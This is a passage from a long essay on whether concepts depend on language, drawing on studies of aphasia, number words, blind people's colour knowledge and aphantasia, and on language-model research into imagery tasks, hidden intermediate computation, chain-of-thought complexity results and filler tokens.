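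Brain scans of healthy people suggest the same thing. Researchers first find a person's language areas by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to something similar but meaningless, such as a list of made-up words. They then measure activity in those areas during other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the areas are largely inactive during arithmetic, logical reasoning, reading computer code and thinking about other people's minds, and that these tasks rely on other parts of the brain.

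A brain scan alone can't show that a task doesn't depend on language, because language may have shaped the areas that perform it. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) draws a comparison with language models. Researchers have found specialised circuits inside models for matching verbs to nouns, and a model probably diagnoses patients by a different mechanism. That wouldn't make its skill at diagnosis independent of language, since it learned medicine from text.

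Lupyan and colleagues also cite studies in which people with aphasia often do worse on reasoning tests that use no words, and have trouble picking out a single respect in which things are alike, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. But a stroke rarely damages only the language areas, and the areas for reasoning are close by, so poor average scores could come from damage to either. Cases of people who have lost nearly all their language and still reason well are better evidence than the poor scores, because even a few would show that adults don't need language for that reasoning.

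They also count against the broadest version of Bermúdez's claim, because a patient who can work out what someone else believes is thinking about a thought. His claim about examining one's own reasoning is harder to dismiss. Buckner cites a 2021 study in which people with aphasia could think in abstract categories, but were slower and less accurate than others at doing so and at judging their own abstract thinking.

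However, nearly everyone in these studies had spoken a language for decades before losing it. Their success shows that an adult can keep and use a concept without its word, but they may have needed words to learn it. Deaf children whose parents don't know sign language are a better test. Fedorenko and colleagues say that some of these children spend years with little or no language and can still learn mathematics, reason about relations between things and build a rich knowledge of the world. Some kinds of reasoning develop late, though. Lupyan and colleagues report that such children struggle with spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Because adults with aphasia do well at understanding other minds, Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language matters more for developing this ability than for using it.

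Fedorenko and colleagues also argue from the design of languages that language is mainly for communication. Common words tend to be short, and across 37 languages, words that depend on each other sit closer together in a sentence than they would by chance. Both make speech easier to produce and understand. Many words are ambiguous, which Noam Chomsky took as a sign that language is mainly for thinking, because ambiguity should get in the way of communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that listeners can usually tell the meaning from context, so speakers can reuse short words, whereas our thoughts don't seem to be ambiguous. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, answers that language isn't for anything, and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing them. But the purpose of language doesn't settle whether concepts need it, because even if language is for communication,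 people could still gain concepts from it that they would never have formed alone.

### Exact numbers

Number is the clearest example. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, speak a language with no words for exact numbers, not even for "one". In a 2008 paper, Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson described matching tasks they had given to Pirahã adults. The experimenter laid out some spools of thread, and the participant had to put down the same number of balloons.

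People made almost no mistakes when the spools stayed in view in a line alongside the balloons. They could put one balloon next to each spool without counting. They did worse when the experimenter hid the spools first, laid them in a line running away from the participant, or dropped them one by one into a container. Their errors also grew with the number of spools, as errors do when people estimate.

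So the Pirahã participants understood what it means for two groups to match exactly, but they lacked a way to keep an exact number in mind once they could no longer pair off the objects. The Pirahã also differ from English speakers in ways other than their number words, such as having little schooling in arithmetic and little need for it in daily life.

A 2011 study by Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues, which Lupyan and colleagues cite, tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional spoken or signed language and communicated with gestures of their own. They lived among people who count, had jobs and used money. When they held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, the number was often close but not exact for groups larger than three. They also made mistakes when matching one group of objects to another. Living in a society that uses numbers was evidently not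 enough to give them exact concepts of larger numbers. However, these adults lacked a whole conventional language, so the study doesn't show that the lack of number words in particular caused their errors.

In a further experiment, published in 2012, Frank, Fedorenko and others gave similar matching tasks to English speakers, who knew all the number words, while a second task occupied their speech. The participants resorted to estimating and made the same kinds of errors as the Pirahã. This is good evidence that words help when people use a concept as well as when they learn it.

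Lupyan and colleagues think number words are typical of vocabulary in general. Almost any child can learn a system of number words, though very few people could invent one. A language contains thousands of such abstractions, which earlier speakers worked out and children learn ready-made. In experiments where everyone has the same experience of some objects, people learn to sort them into categories more easily when the categories have names. Someone who learns the word "mortgage" doesn't have to work out alone that a loan, a house and the lender's right to take the house can usefully be thought of together.

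The main objection is that the benefit might come from having a symbol, which need not be a word. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that someone can reduce a picture of nine objects to the numeral "9" as easily as to the word "nine", and that people with severe aphasia may still be able to calculate. This is fair, but most people learn what "9" means when someone tells them. The two sides also agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language is a critical source of information about the world, and Lupyan and colleagues say that thinking need not take place in words.

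### The three readings applied to people

Under the constitutive reading, a person would have a concept only to the extent that she says or writes the words for it. Studies of aphasia make this very hard to defend, because people who can no longer produce the words can still use the concepts. Even Davidson's argument wouldn't support it, since he requires only that a thinker be able to interpret speech.

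The evidence supports the enabling reading much better, with two qualifications. First, words help with some concepts far more than others. An infant can tell one toy from two, but nobody is likely to keep track of exactly 47 toys without number words or another counting system. Second, words can make a concept easier to learn, and they can also make it easier to use afterwards. The experiment with English speakers is about use, while most of the evidence from deaf children is about learning.

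Good speech is weaker evidence of good reasoning than we tend to assume. If a colleague explains clearly what a mortgage is, we reasonably infer that she understands mortgages. But Fedorenko and colleagues also describe people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability while leaving language close to typical. They can handle word meanings and sentence structure and still have trouble reasoning. However, this doesn't show that they lack the particular concepts they talk about.

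### Inner speech for a larger system

If words extend a mind that already has other abilities, a language model might do the same for a machine. Buckner proposes treating a language model as one part of a larger system, where it would do what inner speech does for people, instead of asking whether it is a mind by itself. Other parts would handle functions like vision, memory and movement, and the language model would connect them by putting goals, plans and results into words that every part can use. This benefit differs from that of chain of thought, which helps a model working alone.

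His examples include a robot system that Google researchers built in 2022. In a simulated task, a person asked it to move coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour. One part of the system described the scene in English, and a language model used the description to choose a goal and a first step, such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl. Another part then reported in words whether the step had worked, and the cycle repeated. When the researchers made one block too heavy to lift and the system received a hint about why the lift had failed, the language model proposed finding a lighter block.

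The robot resembles the child who talks herself through tying her shoes, but it learned in a different order. The child could see and handle things long before she could talk, and many of her first words were for things she already knew. The robot's language model learned its words from text before the researchers connected it to blocks and bowls.

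## Whether a system without mental images must think in words

A child who talks herself through tying her shoes can probably also picture the finished bow. The argument that text-only models must think in words depends on their having no such images. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Aristotle claimed in *De Anima* that nobody can think without mental images.

### Words as labels

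In *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles*, Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a hotel lamp with a triangular lightbulb. He first saw a glass pyramid with sharp edges, then the edges became smooth, and then a triangular fluorescent tube came to mind as an alternative, all before he put anything into words. He had never come across such a bulb, so he wasn't remembering one. He thinks the word "apple" is likewise only a tag for a wordless concept, and that people use the concept to picture an apple, recognise one or taste it in a pie. In his view, the five letters couldn't contain the instructions for drawing an apple. He compares a word to a pointer in a computer program, which gives the location of data but doesn't contain them.

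The essay dates from 2008 and isn't about language models, but it suggests an argument against them. A system that learned only how words relate to other words might have words that point to nothing.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, a concept is a label in working memory, where people keep the few things they are thinking about at the moment. The label combines with other labels as words do in a sentence. It also connects to the systems for sensing, moving and feeling, which use it to simulate a situation. Fisher explains the theory in *Distinctively Human* with the concept of lavender. Someone can use the concept in abstract reasoning, such as inferring from "lavender is a purple plant" that some plants are purple. The same concept also gives her access to what she has stored about lavender, such as its look, its scent, the movements of picking it and its association with remembrance.

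Suppose someone is deciding whether to plant lavender by her front door. She imagines how it would look and how pleasant the bees would sound as she left the house. She also remembers that lavender grows well in south-facing places. According to Shea, she can decide directly from this simulation, without first turning what she imagined into a list of premises.

When Fisher asked ChatGPT about planting lavender by a front door, it gave a helpful list of considerations. She still concludes that language models fail Shea's test, because they can't see, smell or pick lavender and so can't simulate doing so. She adds that they don't seem to have a long-term memory for facts about lavender, because they generate each reply afresh. This second point is less convincing, because if a model writes that lavender needs sun and nothing in the conversation mentioned it, the information must have come from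 its weights. People may also reconstruct a fact each time they recall it.

In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that current models can't run the simulations people run, but he doesn't conclude that they lack concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined more or less strictly. A strict definition could require everything in his account of human thinking, while a looser one could require only the ability to combine ideas freely. The looser definition would include young children, perhaps some animals, and some computer systems. Systems that met only that definition would still lack the kind of inference that simulation allows.

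Shea also thinks a text-only model may have something to simulate with. If it has learned which colours resemble which, it may have a special-purpose colour space in which it could run simulations. That seems possible, but having a colour space is not the same as using it to simulate. Someone who imagines lavender against a red brick wall uses her knowledge of colour to work out whether the two would clash. To show that a model does something similar, researchers would need to find the colour space and show that the model uses it to reach its answers.

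### Whether mental images are pictures

Psychologists have argued for decades about what mental images are. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. The time people took to answer rose linearly with the angle between the two figures, as if they were turning an object in their heads at a steady speed.

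Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images are closely related to visual perception and represent things much as pictures do. Zenon Pylyshyn thought that the mind works with structured descriptions, even when it feels as if we are looking at a picture. In his view, people who imagine an event may reproduce what they know about how it would unfold, including how long it would take. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people have only a "chair" label active in their brains, and points out that scanners can now detect images in the visual cortex. *Artificial Phantasia*, by Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales, reports that the field has largely sided with Kosslyn about most people, but that research on aphantasia has reopened the question.

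Neither answer shows that a language model without mental images must think in words. Pylyshyn's descriptions are closer to Fodor's language of thought than to English sentences. If Pylyshyn was right, people solve the block puzzles without pictures or ordinary words, and a machine might do the same. If Kosslyn was right, people have a format for thinking that a text-only model probably lacks, but the model might still be able to solve the same problems in another format.

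Imagery may also be more than one ability. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, distinguish object imagery, which concerns colour, texture and fine detail, from spatial imagery, which concerns position, distance and movement. Someone can work out whether a sofa will fit through a door without imagining the pattern on its cushions.

### People who cannot picture things

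Between 1 and 4 percent of people report having no conscious mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. The studies that McCarty and Morales cite found that these people do almost as well as everyone else on tasks such as mental rotation and drawing from memory, which they should be unable to do if the tasks required mental pictures. In one study of mental rotation, people with aphantasia were slower than others but more accurate. In another, where people drew scenes from memory, those with aphantasia were worse at remembering the objects but no worse at remembering where things were.

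People with aphantasia often say that they solve problems with verbal strategies, which would support the view that thinking without images means thinking in words. But people are not very good at reporting how they solve problems, and there are at least two other explanations. People with aphantasia might have images without being conscious of them, or they might lack object imagery but still have spatial imagery. The drawing study fits the last explanation well.

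A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay described a chess champion of California who said that neither he nor his father could visualise anything. The father, a London taxi driver, memorised lists of street names in order, while other drivers used mental maps. The son could play chess blindfolded by remembering facts such as which square was under attack along which diagonal, but he thought that being unable to visualise limited how good he could become. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a system of symbols might replace mental images for some purposes, though perhaps less effectively.

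Someone with aphantasia has usually seen apples and streets, but a text-only model has had no visual input, so people blind from birth are a closer comparison, at least for colour.

### Colour without sight

John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn facts such as "marigolds are yellow" but could never really understand colour. Rosen's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* describes a 2021 study in which Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this. They asked blind and sighted adults what colour various things were, how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour, and why.

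The blind participants were less likely than the sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. A banana's colour depends on what kind of fruit it is, and a stop sign's colour helps drivers notice it, whereas a car can be almost any colour its buyer likes. The blind participants shared the sighted participants' understanding of why objects have their colours more reliably than they shared the isolated facts, which is close to the opposite of what Locke expected.

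The two groups also made similar inferences about objects that were new to them, so the blind participants weren't just repeating things they had heard. Barratt, writing in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, thinks their knowledge almost certainly came from language. A later study, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 manufactured objects were likely to have. Bright colours serve the purpose of half the objects, such as fairytale books and fruit candies, but are irrelevant or distracting for the other half, such as instruction manuals and painkillers. The study concludes that people can work out how something looks from what they know about its purpose.

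According to the *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people arrange colours in a circle. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, note that many people born blind associate red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort the same foods into groups. In another study, blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. Some visual knowledge may be hard to pick up from conversation, or blind people may have it but little reason to use it.

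Blind people have touch, hearing and bodies, so their understanding of colour doesn't show that a system with no senses at all could have concepts. But they learned almost everything they know about colour through language, and that was enough for them to understand a good deal about it.

### Colour in text-only models

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou and colleagues, 2021), which Piantadosi and Hill cite, compared models' representations of colour words with a map of how similar colours look to people. The two partly matched, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Simple counts of which words occur near which others also gave some match, although language models did better. These results are mixed evidence against parroting. They show that text contains information about how colours look, but also that a system can recover some of it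 from little more than word associations.

More recent work on several languages found weaker evidence of a match with human colour perception. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that text-only models arrange colours in partly the same way across languages, but that this arrangement corresponds only weakly to a standard colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look. Any match peaks in the middle layers and collapses at the output. The title of *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) describes a similar pattern.

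This pattern makes sense if the last layers are mainly preparing to choose a token. After "The sky was a deep", a model has to give "blue" a much higher probability than "turquoise" or "wet", and how similar the colours look may no longer help much. The pattern also means that judging the model's colour knowledge by its final layer would underestimate it. It is doubtful that such a weak match could serve as the simulator Shea has in mind, since a person whose sense of colour similarity was this rough would often misjudge which colours go together.

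### Assembling an image from instructions

The most direct test of imagination in models is the task in *Artificial Phantasia*, which McCarty and Morales adapted from a 1989 study by Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah. One of the original items has three steps:

1. Imagine a capital letter D.
2. Rotate it 90 degrees to the left.
3. Attach a capital J to the bottom centre.

After the rotation, the straight side of the D is at the bottom and the curve is on top. The J hangs below it with a hook at the end, so the whole shape looks like an umbrella. Another item starts with two capital Bs side by side. Flipping the left one to face left, sliding the two upright lines together and adding a small v on top produces a butterfly.

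None of the instructions mentions an umbrella or a butterfly. McCarty and Morales gave 60 such items, 48 of them new, to 100 people and a range of models. They and a separate group of people then rated how well each answer described a drawing of the finished figure, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "completely", which allowed for more than one reasonable answer. An older analysis of the same experiment used percentages instead.

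| Participant | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 2.97 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3 with an image generator | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 2.53 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly beat the human average. McCarty and Morales also count o3, but its lead is not statistically significant under the stricter threshold they set to account for their many comparisons. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

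GPT-5's scores are the best evidence that a system without mental images relies on words. The more reasoning it wrote before answering, the better it scored, and with minimal reasoning it scored well below the human average. This supports the enabling reading for puzzles with several steps, where each written step can record what the figure looks like so far. It doesn't support the constitutive reading, because GPT-5 presumably didn't acquire the concept of an umbrella by writing a longer answer.

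The models are very unlikely to have learned the answers to the 48 new items from their training data, because McCarty and Morales made those items up for the experiment. Not all the models succeeded on the 12 older items, which might have been in their training data. But using new items rules out only memorised answers. The internet is full of descriptions of letter shapes and pictures made of typed characters, so a model could have learned that a D on its side resembles a dome. People who solve the puzzles also use what they know about letters, so relying on such knowledge may not count against the models.

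A bigger difficulty is that the experiment doesn't isolate learning from text. The models that beat people came from companies that disclose little about their training, and leading models of that period could accept images. No model with openly available weights reached the human average. Qwen 3 VL, which accepts images, scored slightly higher than the text-only Qwen 3, but the difference wasn't significant, and both scored too low for the comparison to be informative. The experiment therefore shows that a system can do the task from written instructions without being shown a picture, but not that it could do so if it had never been trained on images.

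It is also unclear whether the task measures imagery in people. Participants' answers to a standard questionnaire about how vivid their mental images were didn't predict their scores. The only participant with complete aphantasia had the fifth-highest score of the 100, though one person is too few to support much of a conclusion. Of the seven with the most vivid imagery, three came between 18th and 24th and four came 77th or lower. If vivid images don't help people with the task, a model's success at it is weak evidence that the model has images.

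Drawing the intermediate steps didn't help either. o3's average score fell when it used an image generator to draw the figure at each step. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* found the reverse in 2024 with an older model, GPT-4o. When asked which lowercase letter is a circle with a vertical line touching its right side and going down, GPT-4o answered "b" instead of "q". The researchers then had it write code to draw pictures, which it could look at before answering. Its accuracy at following directions around a hexagonal map rose from 8 percent with written reasoning to 61 percent with drawings, but on a square grid it fell from 98 percent to 50 percent.

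The quality of the drawings is probably part of the explanation. Code puts a line exactly where specified, while image generators often make mistakes when combining shapes in a particular arrangement. The square grid also suggests that words work well when a problem is easy to describe. A move like "two squares up and one to the left" is easy to write, but a path through hexagons is much harder to keep track of that way.

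### Telling a model to see

If text contains so much information about how things look, a text-only model might use more of it when told to. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tested this with Qwen3 models trained only on text. They gave each model a caption, asked it to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described, and let it write a continuation.

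They compared the model's activations with those of a vision model that had learned only from images. For each of 1,024 captions, they found the *k* other captions whose activations in the language model were most similar. For each matching picture, they found the *k* most similar pictures according to the vision model. They then calculated how many neighbours the two lists shared:

alignment = average of (shared neighbours / *k*)

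If *k* is ten and the lists for one caption have four items in common, that caption contributes 0.4.

One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish. Without an instruction to see, the model wrote about the dish's origin and where people ate it, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see, the model described fried rice, omelette and toppings, and the nearest neighbours were other foods. In general, an instruction to see made the largest model's activations more like those of the vision model and less like those of an audio model, and an instruction to hear did the reverse.

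The effect depended on the model writing text. When Wang and colleagues measured a single pass over the caption, before the model had written anything, the sensory instruction made the match worse. Longer continuations improved the match up to a point. Removing the sensory words from the model's text reduced the match. Adding random visual words to the captions also reduced it, so the details had to fit the scene.

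This also supports the enabling reading, but it can be described more modestly. The researchers averaged activations over text the model had just written, and activations over a paragraph about rice and omelettes will naturally be about rice and omelettes. The model may have been describing the dish without imagining it. Even so, the knowledge that the dish contains omelette came from the model's weights, because the caption gave only the name.

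The practical benefit was small. In a further test, a model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, and telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14 over 2,334 questions. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) reports that some text-only models can write a plan for a picture in enough detail that its structure survives when an image generator draws it, but the paper doesn't treat this as evidence of private mental imagery.

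### What text leaves out and what pictures add

Colours and umbrellas are only a small part of what people know from experience. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four older models rated about 4,442 words. Some questions were about properties such as how exciting, good or bad something is. Others were about how much people experience it through each of six senses, or through actions with body parts such as the hands or the torso. One question, for instance, was how much people experience a flower by smelling.

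The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. Testing four models on several questions of each type gave 72 comparisons. The models matched the human level of agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for properties not directly tied to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about movement, which would make it harder to learn from text.

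All six successes with the senses and movement came from GPT-4, one of the two models trained on images as well as text. It improved most over the text-only GPT-3.5 on properties closely connected with vision. Gemini's improvement over PaLM, an earlier text-only model from Google, followed a similar but weaker pattern. The newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of images. But a general improvement wouldn't obviously favour visual properties, and learning from images is the simplest explanation.

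Models that take in images have a causal link to how things look that doesn't pass through anyone's description. But a model that can recognise a tomato in a photograph may still be unable to form a mental image of one and rotate it. McCarty and Morales also cite evidence that, in models of this kind, pictorial information disappears in the language model's early layers, which convert it into a form more like language.

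Hayashi and Hirata tested whether an external tool could make up for this. Their puzzles showed a stack of cubes and three alternatives, one of which couldn't be the same stack seen from another angle. People get about 79 percent of these right, and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, got 50 percent without help. The researchers then connected the model to a program that stored each stack in three dimensions, rotated it on command and sent back pictures. With the program, GPT-5.2 scored between 50 and 62.5 percent over ten runs.

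In another version, the model could reset the stacks to a standard position where matching ones looked identical, and its accuracy rose to as much as 97.5 percent. So it could compare two flat pictures well enough, but it had trouble choosing rotations and recognising when it had found a match. It often went back to describing the stacks in words, for example as a flat square of four cubes with another cube below one corner. Supplying this model with pictures evidently did not give it working spatial imagery.

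### From no images to only written words

The evidence makes it plausible that a text-only model has no mental images, if these are pictures of the kind Kosslyn described. To conclude from this that the model can work with a concept only by writing the words for it, we must also assume that a system can think only with pictures or written words.

Human reasoning is a counterexample to this assumption. Someone born blind can work out that two bananas are probably the same colour without picturing them or saying anything. She may use silent words, but that wouldn't mean her concept of colour exists only when she speaks. Fisher doesn't make the assumption either. She concludes that models can't run sensory simulations. A system that couldn't imagine the smell of lavender might still reason about lavender internally.

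*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests the assumption more directly, using a model that takes in images. Researchers had the model write a fixed sentence, such as "This is a photo of a dog," while telling it either to imagine another concept, such as a violin, or not to think about that concept. It wrote exactly the same words both times. Yet for 95 to 99 percent of the concepts tested, the activations in a range of later layers matched the concept more closely when the model was told to imagine it. Both instructions named the concept, so its appearance in the prompt can't explain the difference. Something about the violin was active in the model while it wrote only about a dog, though the result doesn't show that anything like a picture was present.

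A system can also reason about space with neither pictures nor written words. Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, start from the observation that people with aphantasia and people born blind can both have a good sense of space. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, a store that holds numbers for each object's position, angle, size and shape. If a user describes a triangle and a cup and then asks to move the triangle to the right, the model changes the triangle's numbers. Before the model answers a question, such as whether the triangle is now inside the cup, a mask hides all the earlier text so that the model can't work out the answer from the wording. In two-dimensional tests, the model's answers depended on what was in the store.

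## What a model gains by writing its steps down

GPT-5 got better at assembling letters into figures when it wrote more before answering, and the benefit is often much larger in arithmetic. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) gave 200 grade-school word problems to Mistral-7B, a small open model. It solved 5.5 percent when it had to answer at once and 53 percent when it could write out its steps. The enabling reading predicts such results, but they don't show whether the model needs the words themselves or only the extra computation that goes into producing them.

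### The paths that information can take

Besides its text, a model has a memory called the key-value cache. This stores numbers computed from the activations at every layer and position, and attention at later positions can read them. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) define a written step so that it can draw on all the earlier activations. If a model works out near the start of a story that it is winter, it can use this 500 tokens later without having written the word "winter".

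A layer can use a result only if a lower layer produced it, because each layer reads the output of the layer below. If a 40-layer model works something out at layer 30, only layers 31 to 40 can use it at later positions. If the result first appears at layer 40, no layer can use it directly, and it can get back to layer 1 only through the token the model outputs.

Written steps add serial depth, which is the number of operations a model can carry out in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to compute in parallel, but each position still has the same number of layers, so serial depth doesn't increase.

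In the earlier example of 17 × 24, once a model has written down the partial results, 340 and 68, both numbers are input to the first layer, and every layer is available for adding them. A model that has to answer immediately must do the whole calculation in one pass. It can compute 340 and 68 in the same layers, since neither depends on the other, but it has to add them in later layers.

A model might not use this method. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) mentions research in which models added numbers along parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. For 340 + 68, one path might give a number near 410 and the other a last digit of 8, which together give 408.

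Either way the calculation has only a few stages, and large models can do harder ones without writing down any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked models to multiply two four-digit numbers and give only the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 got 71.8 percent right and Gemini 3 Flash got 96 percent. There are 81 million such problems, so the models are unlikely to have memorised most of the answers. They must have used intermediate results that they never wrote down, which is hard to reconcile with the constitutive reading.

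### Proofs about serial depth

Multiplying two numbers takes a few stages, but some problems need more stages as they get longer. Merrill and Sabharwal studied what this means for transformers, the layered design that nearly all language models use. They asked which problems a transformer can solve if it may write *t* intermediate tokens for an input of *n* tokens, where *t* can grow with *n*. Their main result compares it with a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer:

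TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

Here CoT(*t*) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t* written steps. TIME(*t*) is the set that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, SPACE(*s*) is the set it can solve with about *s* cells of memory, and ⊆ means "is contained in". So, up to a constant factor, a transformer needs at most one written token for each step of a Turing machine. They also prove that a Turing machine needs at most roughly *t*² + *n*² steps to do whatever the transformer does.

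| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve | It can't follow every finite-state machine, a device that changes between a fixed number of states as it reads its input. |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that need very little memory | It still can't always tell whether one-way streets connect two places. |
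| About *n* | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others | It can follow any such machine from start to finish. |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | It can solve systems of linear equations. |

These results assume that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The proofs that written steps are sufficient also assume an idealised form of attention, which averages equally over the positions it selects and ignores the rest. They further assume that a position can't attend to itself, and that each layer can rescale a chosen part of its input instead of all of it. The claims about what a transformer can't do depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li,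 Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing transformers with circuits.

A proof of this kind that a transformer can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The limits apply to inputs that grow without bound, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular model can compute 17 × 24 in one pass.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the limits on small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task*. Their hardest task amounts to tracking five cups as they are shuffled. Each instruction rearranges the cups in one of 60 permitted ways, and the model must name the overall rearrangement at the end. Models that wrote down the running result after every instruction were always right, even with 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced those steps with irrelevant tokens just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and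 1.9 percent, the level expected from guessing.

Other models learned to do the task without writing down the running results. With two layers they could follow about 8 instructions, with four about 30, and with eight about 110. This fits the theory well, since more layers allow more steps in sequence. Models that learned to write down only some of the running results fit the theory less well. They did no better than guessing, although a four-layer model could evidently follow several instructions in one pass. Training probably failed to find a method that the models had enough layers to carry out.

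### Reasoning before the first word

Hagendorff and Fabi tried to measure how much a full-sized model can work out before it writes anything. In a typical item, the model had to answer an unrelated question in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The first token of the answer would already be in one language or the other, so the model needed to make the comparison before writing it.

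The benchmark has 4,000 items on eight kinds of reasoning, including cause and effect, other people's beliefs and the positions of objects. Of the 18 models, GPT-4.5 did best, choosing the right language about 75 percent of the time. Grok-2 scored 67.2 percent and Llama 3.1 405B scored 65.6 percent. All of these are old models now, and the test did not include models that reason in writing before they answer.

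English was never the right choice in the main test. Picking between the two languages at random would score 50 percent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21.7 percent and Llama 4 Scout 11.5 percent, presumably because they kept answering in English, the language of the prompt. A low score may therefore reflect a strong habit rather than weak reasoning.

Switching languages whenever a prompt mentions one is unlikely to explain high scores in general, because the models averaged 86.5 percent when Hagendorff and Fabi reversed 800 items so that English was the right choice. But this control is not very informative about the weaker models, since one that always answered in English would have scored 100 percent. In a further test with larger and larger sums, switching was always right, so a model could succeed without adding anything. Hagendorff and Fabi accept that they can't always tell reasoning from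 shortcuts. The best models probably did reason before their first token, though mostly in one or two easy steps.

### Replacing the words with dots

If writing steps down helps only because it gives a model more computation, meaningless tokens, which researchers call filler tokens, should help too. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, are the same for every question, so they carry no information about the answer. A model could still use their positions for calculations, because attention can read the activations there.

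Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that writing dots before the answer can help a model. In one task, the model gets a list of digit pairs and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in each position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. A small transformer did poorly when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100 percent accuracy with dots between the question and the answer.

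The task suits dots because it has many parts that don't depend on one another. Each dot's position can hold the sum of a different two pairs, and a higher layer can check all the sums for a match. The model learned this only after training on worked solutions that split the problem up in the same way. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues also point out that filler tokens can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, whereas written steps can.

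Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler, but later models do. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The model solved 45 percent when it had to answer at once and 51 percent when the numbers from 1 to 300 came before its answer. Dots, lorem ipsum text and repeated copies of the question helped about as much. When the model could reason in writing, it solved 90.6 percent.

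In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points from filler. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy at four-digit multiplication from 71.8 to 81.8 percent. Other models gained less or did slightly worse, and the kind of filler that helped one model often didn't help another. Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on a different arithmetic task, but the researchers couldn't control the start of its replies, so the answers they counted may not be representative. They describe the gains as generally small compared with those from written steps.

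Some of the benefit may not come from extra calculation. In one experiment, filler still helped Qwen3-235B with multiplication when the filler positions had no access to the question, so the model couldn't have been working on that particular problem at those positions.

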